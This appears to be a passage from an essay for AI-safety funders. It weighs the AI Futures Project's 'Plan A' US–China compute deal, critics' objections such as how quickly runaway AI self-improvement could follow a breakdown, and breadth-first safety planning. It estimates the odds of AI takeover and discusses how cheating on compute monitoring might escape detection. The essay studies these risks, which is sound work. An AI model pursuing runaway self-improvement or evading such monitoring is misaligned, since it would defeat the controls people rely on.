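A follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, defends planning in this much detail. It argues that most rival proposals stay abstract to fit many futures, so nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one, and contradictions can stay hidden. Astral Codex Ten adds the political argument that governments facing a crisis turn to whatever plausible plan is ready.

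The deal has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten explains that the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centers, finding 98.5 percent of them by the plan's estimate. Nearly all chips, old and new, would go to licensed data centers open to the other side's auditors. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare. China could still train something dangerous on the missing 1.5 percent, but by the plan's calculations it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way.

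Companies would have to be as open about training as Kokotajlo recommends, though conversations with customers would stay private. They would also have to give up rapid AI self-improvement and let competitors catch up. Each government would regulate its own companies and leave itself open to punishment. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, American data centers might go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

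Under the plan, AI progress would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and large numbers of those systems would work on alignment. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

Lifland estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and a 25 percent chance if companies simply race. For a convinced funder, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely, and a race one point less likely, would therefore cut the risk of a takeover by 0.47 points. The reduction falls to 0.24 points at *q* = 0.75 and 0.05 at *q* = 0.55. The gain also depends on what Plan A displaces. A participant in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought that recent political momentum pointed to a full halt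 and asked why advocates shouldn't use it for that. If a campaign won Plan A by drawing support from a halt, the funder would need to compare Plan A with a halt instead of a race.

### What the critics of Plan A found

Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan overall, raises the most serious technical objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Using the plan's own estimate that ten times the computing power makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast, he calculates that a process that would take a year with 2030's computing power would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

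The threat to destroy a cheat's data centers should prevent this, but only if somebody would detect the cheating, choose to respond, and destroy the machines before the process finished. A delay of a few days could be too long. Davidson worries most about whether anyone would choose to respond. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by losing its own data centers too, and eventually its AI-run factories, while the United States might already have copied its new model elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start the destruction, but here that reluctance would let the cheat go unpunished.

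Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because this keeps the other route open. Governments can add chips later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route, but they are unlikely to agree to demolish data centers they have already built. He isn't sure which route is safer, and thinks the authors aren't either.

Other critics doubt that the two governments would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but make the deal unacceptable in Washington. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has elaborate rules for destroying data centers but none for settling disputes before that point. When the two governments in the scenario disagree about a risky training method, their presidents bargain, threaten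 and yell. The critique also warns that governments able to inspect all those computers could see almost everything people do with AI.

Kokotajlo's side replied that even this much structure is better than none, and that anyone with a better decision procedure should propose it. On surveillance, they replied that Plans B, C and D are worse because fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what those companies did. They added that only a full halt is arguably less frightening. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who hoped Plan A would protect their privacy.

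A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out the gap in its scenario that matters most to the question of who will lead. In the scenario, voters are furious at AI companies and candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas, but nobody proposes that the government take the companies over. The commenter doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

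The plan has already changed, too. By late July, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's. The AI Futures Project now lists a domestic-first version among the alternatives it wants someone to work out in detail, along with a halt, limits on chips and an international project. A funder who agrees with Plan A's goal can therefore still back the wrong first step.

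### Plans that survive a wrong assumption

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens objects to this whole way of planning. A *depth-first* plan is a chain of steps that each depend on some condition, so the plan fails if any condition does. His example is Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which he considers the best from any frontier company. He finds eight conditions in it, including that capabilities don't jump unexpectedly, that tests reveal dangerous abilities, and that the company spends its computing power on alignment even when it could make more money using it for something else. If the eight conditions were independent and each 90 percent likely, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all of them hold.

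A *breadth-first* plan has several actions, and the second still works if the condition the first depends on is false. Google's plan is slightly breadth-first because it includes work to make the model safe and work to limit the damage if it isn't. Dickens calls MIRI's agenda, which has four scenarios, the broadest published plan.

The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of breadth. Conditions for AI safety plans tend to fail together, so a chain of eight may have a better than 43 percent chance of holding, and a set of backups may be less reliable than calculated. Breadth also costs money, which Dickens doesn't discuss.

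Suppose, for illustration, that funders together have 100 units to spend on three possible routes to safety: a domestic law, safeguards inside a state project, and a deal with China. Any one of them would be enough. Each has an independent 50% chance of being politically possible, but even a politically possible route fails if it gets less than some minimum effort.

| Minimum effort per route | Everything on one route | Split between two | Split among three |
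|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 45 units | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 60 units | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Funding all three routes is clearly best if 30 units are enough for each. If a route needs 60, splitting the money three ways guarantees failure, so the funders should pick one. In between, they should fund two routes adequately and drop the third, which can be difficult if each route has supporters on the board. If the same event would close all three routes, such as a government rejecting all limits on AI, the chance of success stays at 50 percent however many they fund.

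Neither strategy helps when a plan needs every part to work. Plan A's deterrent requires detection, destruction and the political will to destroy. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, all three would work only one time in eight. Extra money should go to whichever part it can improve most, though it may do little to strengthen political will.

The minimum budget for a treaty campaign is probably far more than one foundation can pay, but its components often require much less. Before any treaty is signed, engineers can build a device that shows whether a data center is only serving customers, and a domestic regulator could use it too. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR staff member, describes METR's work similarly, as a prototype for auditing that could support a weaker version of Plan A or a stronger version of Plan B. By funding such components, a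 small funder can contribute to a concentrated plan without staking everything on it.

### What hedging does to the people involved

A foundation can prepare for both regimes, but if it wants to influence which one arrives, it has to choose one. Paying one group to campaign for a government takeover and another to campaign against it would mean funding two campaigns and hardly changing *p*.

Even preparing for both outcomes can cost an organization trust. If its company-policy team and clearance team shared an office and a director, a company that used to tell the policy team about its accidents might stop once it noticed that the other team was preparing staff for a government takeover. Officials might in turn wonder whether the specialists were loyal to companies on friendly terms with their employer. No published study measures this loss of trust, so its size is a guess. If it cut the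 value of company work from 10 illustrative points to 8 while companies led, the expected value at *p* = 0.4 would fall from 6.8 to 5.6.

Separate organizations would avoid much of the problem, but they would need a second director, and the field has too few. They would still share a funder, and a company that objected to this would find out. The foundation could tell both sides from the start what it funds and why, and promise that neither team will pass on what it learns in confidence. That promise is easier to keep while companies lead. A specialist with a security clearance may be legally required to keep the government's secrets, while only the policy team's promise protects the companies' secrets.
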